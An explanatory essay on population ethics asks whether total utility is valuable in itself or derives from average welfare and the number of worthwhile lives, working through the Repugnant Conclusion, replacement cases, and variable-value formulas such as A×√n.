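# Is total utility valuable in itself? Aggregate welfare, complex value and the case for improving rather than maximising

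## The question and the terms it uses

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live, at different levels of welfare. The simplest theory in the field, the total view, comes from the classical utilitarians. It ranks one population above another exactly when the sum of everyone's welfare is higher. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that ranking is correct. A less familiar question is why a larger sum of welfare is good, if it is. Perhaps the sum matters in its own right. Or perhaps we want lives to go well and want there to be more good lives, and the sum grows only as a result.

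The second possibility came up in a 2012 online discussion between two participants. One said that he really valued average happiness, then half withdrew the claim. The other replied that he probably valued something less simple. Average happiness rises if somebody kills the unhappy. It also rises if, in a world where everyone is tortured for twenty-four hours a day, somebody creates a person who is tortured for only twenty-three. And one person with a welfare of 100 gives the same average as a trillion people with a welfare of 100 each, though hardly anyone would call those two universes equally good. The number of worthwhile lives, meaning lives with positive welfare that are good for the people who live them, also seems to matter. So the commenter wondered whether total utility was a terminal value for him at all, or whether it rose as a side effect of his wanting a higher average and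 more worthwhile lives. He added that he tried to improve utility because maximising it made him nervous. He thought that value is complex, and that anyone who defines utility too narrowly and then maximises it may lose something important.

The topic involves three claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. The first is that a larger total is good only because other things are good. The second is that a single simple quantity, used as a target, leaves out some of what matters. The third is that we should improve rather than maximise. A hedonist may think that a total of pleasure is good only because the moments of pleasure are good. He accepts the first claim but can still maximise, since on his view pleasure leaves nothing out. Somebody else may agree that value is complex and conclude that we should build a richer measure and maximise that. A third person might take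 total welfare to be the one basic good and still settle for improvement because she distrusts her own forecasts. The second claim gives the third some support, but mainly for people who have no better measure.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Part of the trouble in 2012 was the word "utility". The participant who had started from average happiness said he valued other people's happiness, freedom and fulfilment, but did not value their utility functions at all, which he saw as pieces of mathematics. The other admitted that he had been using "utility" to mean something like the sum of everything a person values.

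The word "utility" has long caused confusion. *Utility* (Broome, 1991) begins with its ordinary English meaning, usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed this to a thing's tendency to bring somebody benefit or happiness, or to keep harm away. Nineteenth-century economists such as Jevons then applied the word to the effect instead of the cause, so that utility became a measure of the person's happiness. From Pareto onwards, and especially after the 1930s, economists set out to explain behaviour by preferences alone, but kept "utility" as the name for the numbers that represent those preferences.

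Two senses of "utility" remain. In the welfare sense, utility is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. In the technical sense, it is the number that a utility function *u* assigns to an outcome, where *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. The agent may prefer *x* for any reason, including a moral one. According to *Lessons from economics*, this technical use does not imply that utility is a person's good, but economists tend to assume that a thing is better for someone exactly when she prefers it, and their use of the word in both senses encourages the assumption.

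The option with the higher utility for a person can leave her with lower welfare. Suppose Marta inherits some money and could either spend it on a year of travel she has wanted since she was a student or give it anonymously to a clinic in a country she will never visit. She would love the travel, and she will never hear what became of the clinic, but after some thought she prefers to give, and does. A utility function for Marta might assign 2 to giving and 1 to travelling, while her welfare might be 60 if she gives and 70 if she travels.

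This description conflicts with desire satisfactionism, which Heathwood (2015) describes in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* as the theory that our lives go better just when we get what we want. He remarks that welfare economists often assume it, perhaps because it seems to make welfare easier to measure. If all desires count, the theory implies that the gift made Marta's own life go better, so she gave nothing up, which is hard to believe. A defender can restrict the theory to desires about one's own life, but then the two numbers differ again.

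The distinction matters when we add utilities. Suppose Ann prefers *a* to *b* and Bob prefers *b* to *a*. If we represent Ann's preferences by 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and Bob's by 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, then *a* totals 3 and *b* totals 4. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten represents her preferences equally well, but *a* now totals 21 and *b* totals 13. A meaningful total therefore requires measuring everyone's welfare in the same unit. It also requires a fixed zero if the number of people can vary, because adding five points to every life doesn't change the ranking of two populations of the same size, but favours the larger of two populations of different sizes.

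In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick took welfare to be happiness, a surplus of pleasure over pain. He held that every pleasure and pain must have some quantity, positive, negative or perhaps zero, that we can at least roughly weigh against any other. Without this assumption, he thought, the idea of maximising the sum would be a mathematical absurdity, and he conceded that any doubts about the assumption count against utilitarianism too.

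Whether maximising is something to fear also depends on which of the two senses is meant. If a utility function represents everything an agent cares about, then by definition no available outcome is better by her standards than the one that maximises it. The commenter feared that somebody would maximise a narrower quantity, such as happiness, instead of that function.

### Total and average

Take a population of *n* people with welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ. Total utility is the sum of these levels. Average utility is the total divided by *n*. It follows at once that

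total utility = average utility × number of people.

Sidgwick used this identity in Book IV, chapter 1, to determine how large a population a utilitarian should want. If more people can live at the same average happiness, and that average is positive, utilitarianism favours more people. If extra people lower the average, Sidgwick argued, we must weigh the happiness they enjoy against the happiness the others lose, and growth should stop where the product of numbers and average happiness is greatest. Political economists of the school of Malthus had often assumed that growth should stop where the average is greatest, and many utilitarians, he thought, had overlooked the difference.

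Adding a person can raise total welfare while lowering the average. If *n* people have an average welfare of *a*, and a newcomer with welfare *w* lowers the welfare of each of them by *d*, the total rises if *w* is greater than *nd*. The average rises only if *w* is greater than *a* + *nd*, which is higher by the whole of the existing average. For example, in a town of 1,000 people with an average welfare of 60, a newcomer who lowers every resident's welfare by 0.02 needs a welfare above 20 to raise the total and above 80 to raise the average. A newcomer whose welfare is between 20 and 80 raises the total but lowers the average.

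Sidgwick's argument depends on average happiness being above zero, because adding lives at a negative average would lower the total. He knew that thoughtful people had denied that human life is, on balance, happy. He replied that nearly everyone, in nearly all circumstances, treats their own death or that of people they love as a terrible thing to be avoided. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, because people may dread death for reasons that have little to do with their balance of pleasure and pain. He also granted that common sense would find the exactness of his formula somewhat absurd, but he kept it as a standard for reasoning that will always be rough in practice.

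The identity is consistent with different views about which quantities matter in themselves. The commenter treated the average and the number of people as the things worth having, and the total as their product. But we compute an average by dividing a total, so somebody could equally start from the total. Or we could treat the welfare of particular people, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, as what matters. Even someone who cares about the average and the number need not combine them by multiplying. The commenter himself gave extra people much less weight than the average, which points towards a variable-value view, on which each further worthwhile life adds less value as the population grows.

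### Good as a means, good in itself, good because of its parts

Money is the standard example of instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives an example in which money is good because it buys a vanilla latte, the latte is good because it leads to a caffeine high, and the high may in turn be good only for what it leads to. The usual argument is that this chain must eventually reach something that is good, and not just for what it leads to. That thing has terminal value, which philosophers more often call final value.

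Total utility fits badly into such a chain, because a rise in the total does not produce better lives in the way that money produces coffee. The link between better lives and a larger total is arithmetical. When every member of a fixed population becomes better off, the total has already gone up. "Side effect" is not quite the right phrase either, because a side effect has a cause.

Heathwood draws a second, more helpful distinction, dividing the things that are good in themselves into basic and derivative. A thing's value is derivative when it comes from the value of the more basic things that compose it. His example is a whole life. A good life is good in itself for the person who lives it, not because of something further that it brings about. But its value is derivative, because we explain it at least in part by the goodness of what happens in it.

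Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, makes the same point with a holiday visit to one's family. The visit as a whole may be valuable for its own sake, but only because of the time with relatives, not the night in a hotel. We explain both instrumental and derivative value by the value of something else, which is a consequence in the first case and, on Perrine's account, a part in the second. Something with derivative value of this kind is still a fitting object of love or care, which a mere means need not be, so a person can call total utility derivative without treating it as a mere means.

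The distinction is meant to prevent double counting. Perrine imagines a whole made up of three states of affairs, A, B and C, where A is worth 10 and the others nothing. If we add up the value of every part short of the whole, we count A by itself, with B and with C, and get 30. The correct total is 10, because only A, the basic item, should be counted.

Welfare can also be counted twice by mistake. If each person's welfare is a basic good, treating the total as a further good counts the same welfare again. When only welfare matters, this doubles every figure and leaves the ranking unchanged, but when other goods matter too, it can change the ranking. Suppose one policy scores 100 for welfare and 30 for equality, and another scores 110 and 15. The first wins by 130 to 125, but if welfare is counted twice, the second wins by 235 to 230. Whether the total is a separate basic good can therefore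 decide a choice, at least for anyone who thinks something besides welfare matters.

"Intrinsic" is used in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* observe that hedonists often allow lives and whole worlds to be intrinsically good, although these contain much besides pleasure, and that some writers use "intrinsic" to mean just "nonderivative". Someone who denies that total utility has intrinsic value may therefore mean that it is good only as a means, or merely that its value is not basic. The 2012 suspicion makes most sense as the second, milder claim.

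Heathwood separates welfare, which is good for someone, from value *simpliciter*, which we ascribe to a situation when we call it simply a good one. A defender of total utility has to claim the second kind of value for it, since no one person experiences the total. This claim is easy to make on one theory, which holds that goodness simpliciter just is the sum of what is good for each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this theory would take a good deal of work to make precise. For example, people say that an outfit is bad for a tan line, but nobody wants to include the good of tan lines in the sum. At the other extreme, Philippa Foot argued that talk of what is simply good is shorthand for what is good for somebody we have left unmentioned. If she was right, total utility has no value of its own.

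### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that some huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent lives. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it has done more than any other implication of the total view to make people doubt it. For example, ten billion people, each with a welfare of 80, have a total welfare of 800 billion. If a life barely worth living has a welfare of 0.1, any population of more than eight trillion such lives has a higher total, so the total view ranks it as better.

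A life "barely worth living" has slightly positive welfare, so it is good for the person who lives it. A life of misery that someone merely cannot bring himself to end is different, and may well have negative welfare. The conclusion compares two populations, as some participants in the 2012 discussion pointed out. It does not imply that a society with fixed resources should spread them over as many poor lives as it can, because the same resources might produce a larger total in fewer, better lives.

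Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion means rejecting the total view, but it leaves open whether the total has basic value. Total welfare might be one basic good among several, with the quality of the best lives as another that outweighs it in this case. Someone can also accept the conclusion, and every other ranking the total view gives, and still think the sum is good only because each life in it is good for the person who lives it.

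## Valuing the sum, or valuing each person

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, which would give Ravi ten more good years or Lena two. A utilitarian doctor would give it to Ravi, for either of two reasons. She may want the world to contain as much welfare as possible, and the drug produces more if Ravi takes it. Or she may think that Ravi and Lena matter equally, that each has a claim on the drug, and that the fair way to settle the conflict is to give equal weight to equal benefits. She compares ten years with two in both cases, but she values total welfare in itself only in the first.

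Will Kymlicka drew this distinction in a 1988 paper, *Rawls on Teleology and Deontology*. John Rawls had classified utilitarianism as teleological, meaning that it defines the good independently of the right, and then defines right action as whatever maximises the good. On this reading, the goal is the greatest total. People matter as places where good occurs, and we count everyone equally because leaving somebody out would miss some of the good. Kymlicka offered another reading, which Eyal quotes in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism* (2014). On this second reading, each person's life matters equally, so each person's interests deserve equal consideration, and we add the interests up because that is how to be fair to people who want incompatible things. Maximisation then happens only "as a by-product". Kymlicka was not a utilitarian on either reading, but he found equal consideration underlying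 Bentham's argument and in later utilitarians such as James Griffin and John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's theorems supply a separate argument for adding welfare up.

The by-product resembles the "side effect" of the 2012 discussion, but Kymlicka's utilitarian arrives at it by trying to treat each person fairly.

Eyal finds a fallacy in how Kymlicka labels these thinkers. Kymlicka calls them utilitarians but not consequentialists, apparently because they don't think producing the best consequences is what makes acts right. But by that test they aren't utilitarians either, since they think what makes acts right is giving everyone equal consideration, not maximising total utility. This seems correct, and it makes the contrast clearer, because someone who starts from equal consideration does not treat the total as basic.

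A person can even maximise the total while believing that a larger total is sometimes a worse outcome. Eyal imagines a judge who must decide whether to punish an evil assassin who is now quadriplegic. Punishment would harm the assassin, deter nobody and console nobody. The judge believes the world would still be better, all things considered, if the assassin got what she deserves. But the judge lets the assassin go because she thinks compassion always requires us to maximise utility. Eyal admits that the judge's position is odd, but it is consistent.

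The two routes lead to the same answer as long as the same people exist whatever we do. They can lead to different answers when we choose how many people there will be. Suppose an island of 100 people, each with a welfare of 50, could double its population at the cost of bringing everyone down to 30. The total would rise from 5,000 to 6,000, so anyone whose goal is the greatest total has a reason to go ahead. Someone guided by equal consideration will ask whose interests are in conflict. Each islander would lose 20. The extra hundred would gain only if the islanders created them, and if the islanders don't, they have ignored nobody's interests. A utilitarian can count the interests of possible people too, which again favours the larger population, but she then needs an argument that we can be unfair to someone who never exists. Equal consideration supports adding up welfare within a given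 population much better than it supports the total view.

### The separateness of persons

A prudent person puts up with the dentist because it spares her worse pain later. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as though we were all a single person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". But this describes only some of the ways utilitarians reach their view. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism never treat society as one individual, and Kymlicka's equal-consideration reading starts from distinct people with competing interests.

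Critics can object to the results instead of the reasoning. Robert Nozick argues that the dentist's patient gets the healthy teeth, but somebody we harm for the sake of others gets nothing back, and his is the only life he has. Utilitarians reply that the people who would benefit have only one life each, too. R. M. Hare added that having equal concern for people just is giving equal weight to their interests. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer observe that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts that we may sometimes make one person worse off to benefit another. These replies defeat a general ban on uncompensated sacrifice, but somebody can still accept the tax and think we may not kill one person to save five.

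A different worry is that utilitarianism makes people replaceable. Singer described it as treating sentient beings like receptacles of something valuable, so that breaking one does not matter if we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell, a defender of utilitarianism, distinguishes two ways of thinking of people like this and argues that a utilitarian can avoid both.

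The cruder way is to care about pleasure and pain without caring that they are good or bad for anyone. If Bob is in agony, a utilitarian of this kind relieves him only because there is agony that she can remove. Chappell calls her view utility fundamentalism and contrasts it with welfarism, the view that suffering is bad because it is bad for the person who suffers. If a utilitarian of each kind became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob in itself, the welfarist would no longer see a reason to remove it for its own sake, but the utility fundamentalist would still try to remove it.

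Welfarism alone doesn't solve the problem, though. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. She works out that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Connie may well believe that poison is bad because it is bad for its victims, but she is still making a moral mistake. Chappell attributes this to her having only one ultimate desire, for as much welfare as possible, which either rescue would satisfy equally well.

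Chappell calls the theory behind this attitude token-monistic utilitarianism, because it gives terminal value to a single thing, aggregate welfare. His alternative, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, gives separate terminal value to each person's welfare. A good utilitarian then has one desire for Bob's welfare and another, equally strong, for Sally's. If she can save only one of them, she has no preference between them, but she is torn because either choice means losing something she cares about. Chappell compares this to choosing between saving a great painting and an equally great sculpture, as opposed to choosing between two equally good ways to save the same painting.

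*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the contrast between valuing the sum and valuing each person is a straw man. Lazar argued that aggregate well-being just is the well-being of individuals taken together, and asked how anyone could value the whole for its own sake and not the parts. But people do have attitudes like this. Chappell says he would be indifferent between equally pleasant massages of his left foot and his right. He wants a certain amount of that pleasure, and each foot's pleasure matters to him as a contribution to the amount. He calls such a contribution a constitutive means, since it makes up part of the goal instead of causing it. Similarly, someone who wants to be rich may not care which banknotes she owns. So it is possible to value welfare in this way, even if few utilitarians would want to.

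According to Chappell's token-pluralism, each person's welfare is good in itself, and the total is good because its parts are. In a fixed population, this theory can rank outcomes exactly as token-monism does, but the reason for the ranking and the attitude that goes with it are different. Spending five dollars to earn ten leaves nothing to regret, but when we harm one person to benefit another more, the harm is still regrettable for the sake of the person harmed.

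A critic may say that regret is easy, and that taking people seriously as individuals would mean refusing to add their interests together at all. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues instead that a view fully respects the separateness of persons only if it implies that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one. This argument has some force, because if each victim matters separately, it is hard to see why the fifth should add less than the first.

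The difficulty comes with small benefits. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match. Intuitively, it does not matter how many people are watching. Derek Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers, rather than because their pleasures don't add up. He also argued against rounding small benefits down to zero. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we could make that choice once for each person, and everyone would gain a year. If we chose the minutes every time, everyone would gain about two years. Chappell and Meissner extend the point to a single choice, arguing that an extra minute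 for everyone is worth the same whether or not we repeat it. This is a strong argument for adding benefits up, but it applies equally to someone who values each person separately.

Token-pluralism is harder to reconcile with the total view when the people are merely possible. Chappell first considers Harry, a real person of whom the utilitarian has never heard. She can't want Harry's welfare in particular, but she can have a general concern for strangers that stands in for the desires she would form if she knew them. A child who is never born is a harder case, since there is no particular person for such desires to be about. Chappell answers that we can still have distinct desires that Bill have a happy child and that Max have one. We have these desires, he suggests, "for the sake of the world, perhaps". This is a real concession, because the theory was attractive for replacing concern for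 an aggregate with concern for people, and here the concern is impersonal again.

### Killing and replacement

The hardest test for both routes is a case in which somebody kills a person painlessly and without warning, and creates a slightly happier person to take her place. Suppose Nora is forty, her life so far has given her 40 units of welfare, and the rest would give her 40 more. Her replacement would have a lifetime welfare of 41. The total is 80 if Nora lives on and 81 if she is replaced, so the total view ranks replacing her as better. Total utilitarianism, which tells us to bring about the highest total we can, therefore implies that it would be wrong to let Nora live.

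In 2012 a critic of total utilitarianism argued that if we could kill a billion people and create a billion and one of comparable happiness, the theory would require us to do it. By the same reasoning, it would be better to kill whole families and communities, so that nobody is left to grieve, and best to replace the entire human species with a slightly larger population. So that readers would not dismiss this as fantasy, he gave a real-world example. People in rich countries seem only a little happier than people in poor ones and use far more resources, so perhaps, on this theory, we should kill the rich, apart from the farmers, the scientists and enough staff to support them, and let the poor multiply. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the "support staff" might be most of the economy. The critic accepted this but thought the theory would still imply that we should kill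 a great many people. In his view, a theory with these implications needs very strong arguments in its favour, though he did not claim that repugnance settles the question.

In practice, killing spreads terror and grief, and it wastes the years that went into raising and educating the victim. Those effects lower the total, which gives any utilitarian good reason to oppose actual killing. But Nora's example leaves them out, so they give a utilitarian no reason to object in her case.

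Valuing Nora's welfare separately doesn't help much either. A token-pluralist will regret her death for her own sake, but if her remaining 40 units and the newcomer's 41 differ only in size, he still has to rank the replacement higher. A commenter on Chappell's *equal vs identical value* (2009) made a similar distinction. Some utilitarians think it matters that experiences are good for the people who have them, but that it doesn't matter which people have which experiences. They don't treat people as mere receptacles, but on their view people are still replaceable.

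Treating death as a harm of its own does change the verdict. Death usually prevents future goods, but Chappell suggests that it is also bad because it cuts short a person's plans and projects. If this harm lowers Nora's lifetime welfare by 5 units, to 35, the total with the replacement falls to 76, and it is better that she lives. In general, the replacement raises the total only if *n* is greater than *r* + *h*, where *n* is the newcomer's lifetime welfare, *r* is the welfare the victim has left, and *h* is the harm of having her projects cut short.

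This reply leaves the total view intact, because it changes what we add up and not how we rank the sums. But it requires giving up Sidgwick's hedonism, since someone who dies without warning never feels her plans fail. It also protects people only up to a point, since a newcomer with a welfare of 46 would again outweigh the loss to Nora. We could make *h* larger, but if we made it much larger, we would have to say that a happy child who dies at fifteen would have been better off never existing. The reply also gives little protection to a baby, who has no projects yet.

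The other reply distinguishes two kinds of reason. When we save Nora, we have a person-directed reason to help her and an impersonal reason to want the world to contain more good life. When we create someone new, we have only the impersonal reason. Suppose the impersonal reason makes up a fraction *C*, between 0 and 1, of the whole. Nora's remaining welfare then counts in full and the newcomer's is multiplied by *C*, so the replacement is preferable only if *Cn* is greater than *r*. If *C* is a half, the newcomer would need a welfare above 80, twice what Nora has left. One advocate of this hybrid view said he would be most comfortable with a value of about 0.5, but could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives a threshold between 50 and 200.

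The hybrid view explains why most people would rather pay for bed nets that save children from malaria than for fertility treatment that produces the same number of extra children. But accepting it means giving up the total view. With *C* at a half, we may have reason to prefer an outcome in which existing people survive over another with the same total. An advocate can say the total still measures the impersonal value of the world, but then impersonal value is only part of what should guide our choice.

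Defenders of the total view have pressed this point with a pair of cases. In one, a woman wants a baby, and you can instantly create one for her in an artificial womb. In the other, she has just given birth, and you can save her baby from a painless death. Both end with one healthy child and an equally happy mother, so the defenders ask why it should matter which you did. Their opponent replied that it doesn't matter in retrospect, once the child exists and can be glad of it. It matters beforehand, because only in the second case is there already somebody to care about. What we should prefer then depends on when we are choosing, which a defender of the total view will find arbitrary. But people do care about those who already exist in a way they don't care about those who might, and it would be strange if that were simply an error.

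Another defender suggested that at each moment of a life one person stops existing and another begins, so replacement happens all the time. The advocate replied that shooting someone would then be a kind of contraception, since it would only prevent the next person from existing.

Neither reply rules out replacement altogether. As long as *C* is above zero, enough happy newcomers will outweigh Nora. If *C* is a half, three newcomers with 41 units each would be enough. Anyone who thinks we may not kill Nora, however many newcomers there are, will need a principle about what we may do to people, and not only about how good the results are. Replacing people with creatures that have simpler wants also raises the problem of what a measure of welfare leaves out.

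### Foot's doubt about "the best state of affairs"

Philippa Foot defended principles of that kind in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), where she argued that it is sometimes morally permissible to do less than what is best overall. This sounds paradoxical because it seems to let us knowingly prefer a worse world to a better one, but Foot doubted that the comparison makes sense in the abstract. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a 2002 interview published in Voorhoeve (2009), she recalls that she could never make sense of ideas like "the best state of affairs", as she could of virtues and vices. Voorhoeve explains that, on her approach, a good state of affairs in the everyday sense is the kind of thing a benevolent person should want.

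If Foot is right, the paradox disappears. A benevolent person wants others to live and do well, so she has reason to call it a better outcome when five people survive than when one does. But benevolence is only one virtue. Justice forbids killing Nora, and when a just person refuses to kill her, there is no standard outside benevolence by which the refusal makes the world worse. Foot thought that rights have a basis in human needs, since a society depends on strict rules against such things as killing someone and taking their tools. As a utilitarian may point out, this appeals to good consequences, but they are the consequences of having a rule that people treat as strict, so Foot is not committed to breaking it whenever the sum would be larger.

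Foot also thought that the idea of benefiting someone has moral limits. Suppose somebody had made it possible for Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children, to go on enjoying their horrible pleasures. Foot denied that this would have benefited them. A hedonist will disagree, and could say that the benefit to the Wests is part of what makes the case offensive. But if Foot is right, we can't work out even one person's contribution to the total without first making a moral judgement.

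Foot's doubt is a weaker objection to adding up people's welfare within benevolence. If a benevolent person can rescue either one stranger or five, and justice is not at stake, she still has to compare the options, and she will probably count. It is much less clear that benevolence gives her any reason to want more people to exist. Chappell's suggestion that we might want possible children to exist for the sake of the world relies on the notion that Foot could not make sense of.

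### Refusing to rank populations

Some people conclude that ranking whole populations is a mistake. One of them, responding to a draft book on the subject, said he rejects the question of whether a world with a given number of extra people at a given level of happiness would be better. He argued that nobody will ever have the power to choose between such worlds. When he and his partner had a child, they thought about the kind of life they wanted and the commitments they could make, not about whether the world is better with one more person in it. He also denied that anything can be preferable without being preferable to someone in particular.

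One participant asked him what a senator should do about a tax reform that would raise the birth rate. He answered that it depends on how the reform works. Cheaper day care gives people more choice about having children and more expensive contraception gives them less, and we can judge both without deciding how many people there ought to be. Somebody then asked about a couple who know that any child they conceive will have a devastating illness and live in constant pain. Surely the couple should consider the child's welfare, the questioner suggested, and that is already population ethics. It is, in a small way, but a person can believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life without believing that every possible population has a place in a single ranking.

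The philosopher Johann Frick has a theory that would explain this combination. He argues that we care about welfare because we care about people, and not the other way round. He compares creating a person to making a promise. If I make a promise, I have a reason to keep it, but I have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Similarly, if we create people, we have reason to make sure their lives go well, but the fact that a life would go well is no reason to create it. Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise we know we can't keep.

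In *Genethics*, David Heyd asks what it could mean that God found the newly created world very good. It could be good for God, good for the people in it, or simply good, but the third answer is empty if value needs somebody for whom things are valuable. A later proposal, which builds on Frick and Heyd, starts from people's interests and goals. On this view, creating people can be judged from the point of view of those who exist or certainly will exist, or of those who might, and there is no fact about how to combine the two. Just as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be models of athletic fitness, one person may reasonably devote herself to helping existing people while another tries to bring about as many happy lives as possible. The second person can still add up welfare as the total view does, but she can't say that those who decline to join her are mistaken.

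Refusing to rank populations is most plausible when we compare billions of imaginary lives with trillions of others. It is harder to maintain when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a government can adopt one of two energy policies, and over two centuries entirely different people would be born under each. Under one policy, people would have good lives, and under the other, lives only just worth living. No one born under the worse policy could complain that they would have been better off under the alternative, since they would not have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Nearly everyone thinks the government should choose the policy with the better lives, and in thinking so they rank two populations with no members in common.

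## Building the total out of average welfare and the number of lives

We need a rule for ranking two populations that have no members in common. The 2012 commenter suspected that his rule depended on how well people live on average and how many worthwhile lives there are, and that he favoured a larger total only because it comes with more of both. We can test this by writing the value of a population as *V*(*A*, *n*), a function of its average welfare *A* and the number of people *n*.

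If *V* is *A* × *n*, the value of a population is its total utility. Someone who thinks that average welfare and numbers are the basic goods will then rank every pair of populations as the total view does. The two views disagree only about why one population is better than another, which no choice between populations can settle. Their rankings also match if *V* is any other function that always rises with *A* × *n*, such as its cube. With any other kind of function, the two views rank some pairs differently.

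When welfare is positive, raising both *A* and *n* raises the total. If ten people at 10 become twelve people at 11, the total goes from 100 to 132, which is an improvement under nearly every theory. So the commenter learned little from noticing that he liked such changes. He needed a case in which one population has the higher average and the other has more people.

The formula uses the number of people, whereas the commenter used the number of worthwhile lives. These numbers are the same if every life is worthwhile. But in a world where everyone suffers constant torture, no life is worthwhile, so multiplying *A* by the number of worthwhile lives would give zero however bad the torture was. Counting everyone and letting *A* be negative is simpler.

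Ten people with a welfare of 10 each have a total welfare of 100, while a hundred people with a welfare of 1.01 each have a total of 101. On the total view, the larger population is therefore better. Anyone who thinks the smaller population is better does not rank populations by their totals alone.

This doesn't show that the total has no basic value, because the totals are so close that a small weight on something else is enough to reverse the order. Suppose somebody values total utility for its own sake but also adds 0.12 points for every point of average welfare. The ten people then score 101.2 and the hundred about 101.1. Somebody else might hold what philosophers call a critical-level view, and subtract 1 from each person's welfare before adding up because she thinks a life has to be better than that to improve the world. The ten people then score 90 and the hundred score 1, although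 the average plays no part. Raising the hundred people's welfare to 3, for a total of 300, would be a more revealing test. Someone who still prefers the ten is giving up two-thirds of the available total, and needs a substantial reason.

*The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox* (Ghatanathoah, 2012) is an online dialogue between a cable salesman and a customer. In the discussion below it, Ghatanathoah proposed an "overall value" made up of several goods, including new worthwhile lives, better lives for existing people, and equality. Each good adds less value the more of it there already is relative to the others. Ghatanathoah was not sure whether total utility was a separate good or a side effect of two of the others.

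### A worked example: *A* × √*n*

Multiplying average welfare by the square root of the population is one simple way to give extra people some weight, but less and less as the population grows. Here is how that formula scores the ten-against-a-hundred pair and two more of the comparisons that troubled the commenter.

| Populations compared | Total | Average | *A* × √*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10; a hundred people at 1.01 | 100; 101 | 10; 1.01 | 31.6; 10.1 |
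| One person at 100; a trillion people at 100 | 100; 100 trillion | 100; 100 | 100; 100 million |
| Ten people at −24; the same ten and one more at −23 | −240; −263 | −24; −23.9 | −75.9; −79.3 |

On *A* × √*n*, the population of ten is clearly better than the population of a hundred. If a population becomes ten times as large, average welfare can fall to a tenth on the total view before the change counts as a loss. With the square root, it can fall only to about a third, so a hundred people would need a welfare of at least 3.2 each to match ten people at 10. The formula also ranks a trillion people at 100 far above one person at 100.

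The bottom row is the torture case, with one point of negative welfare for each hour of torture a day. The average view counts creating the eleventh person as an improvement. In a worse example, it ranks a hundred billion people at −99.9 above a single person at −100, because the average is a tenth of a point higher, although the larger population contains nearly a hundred billion times as much misery. This is probably the most damaging objection to the average view, and few philosophers now defend it. On *A* × √*n*, the larger population scores about −31.6 million and the single person −100.

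So far the formula matches the commenter's judgements, but only because the newcomer suffers almost as much as everyone else. Suppose the eleventh person instead suffers for ten hours a day, with a welfare of −10. The score then rises from −75.9 to −75.4, so adding this person counts as an improvement, which nobody who objected to the original case would accept.

The algebra explains why. Since *A* is the total *T* divided by *n*, *A* × √*n* equals *T*/√*n*. Adding one person with welfare *w* to a large population changes this by roughly

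(*w* − *A*/2) / √*n*.

A newcomer therefore raises the score only if her welfare is above about half the existing average. When the average is 60, she needs a welfare above about 30, and when it is −24, above about −12. This threshold is halfway between zero, the total view's threshold, and the whole average, the average view's threshold. With the more general formula *A* × *n*ᵖ, where *p* is between 0 and 1, the threshold is about (1 − *p*) × *A*. Raising *p* makes the torture problem smaller but removes it only when *p* reaches 1, which gives the total view.

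It also follows that whether a new life is good depends on how well everyone else lives, including people it will never affect, so we have to give up separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that under certain circumstances many views without separability agree with those that have it. Giving it up may therefore matter less than it seems to when we weigh the long-term survival of civilisation against the welfare of people alive now.

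The commenter also objected to averages because killing unhappy people raises them. That is true if we count only people who are alive. Suppose 99 people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1. Killing the unhappy person raises the average from 9.91 to 10. It also raises *A* × √*n* from 99.1 to 99.5, so that formula faces the same objection. But if we count everyone who ever lives, and measure their welfare over a whole lifetime, the victim stays in the population and loses whatever good her remaining years would have held, so killing her lowers both scores. Supporters of either formula should count lives this way, which mostly removes the objection.

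### Views on which extra lives count for less

The square root makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. Ten billion people at 80 score 8 million on *A* × √*n*. A population at 0.1 would need more than 6.4 quadrillion people to score higher, about 800 times the eight trillion it would need to exceed on the total view. But √*n* grows without limit, so some population is always large enough.

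In *Value and Population Size* (1983), Thomas Hurka argued that the value of adding people depends on how many there are. Adding one person seems to contribute a great deal if only ten others will ever live, and much less, at the same level of welfare, if a hundred billion will. A theory of this kind can be close to the total view when the population is small and close to the average view when it is large.

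Yew-Kwang Ng worked out a simple version in 1989. He multiplied average welfare by

*f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1. The first person counts as 1, the next as *k*, the next as *k*², and so on. However many people there are, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*). Ng called the theory X′, after Theory X, Parfit's name for the theory of population that he hoped somebody would discover. Ng didn't endorse X′ himself.

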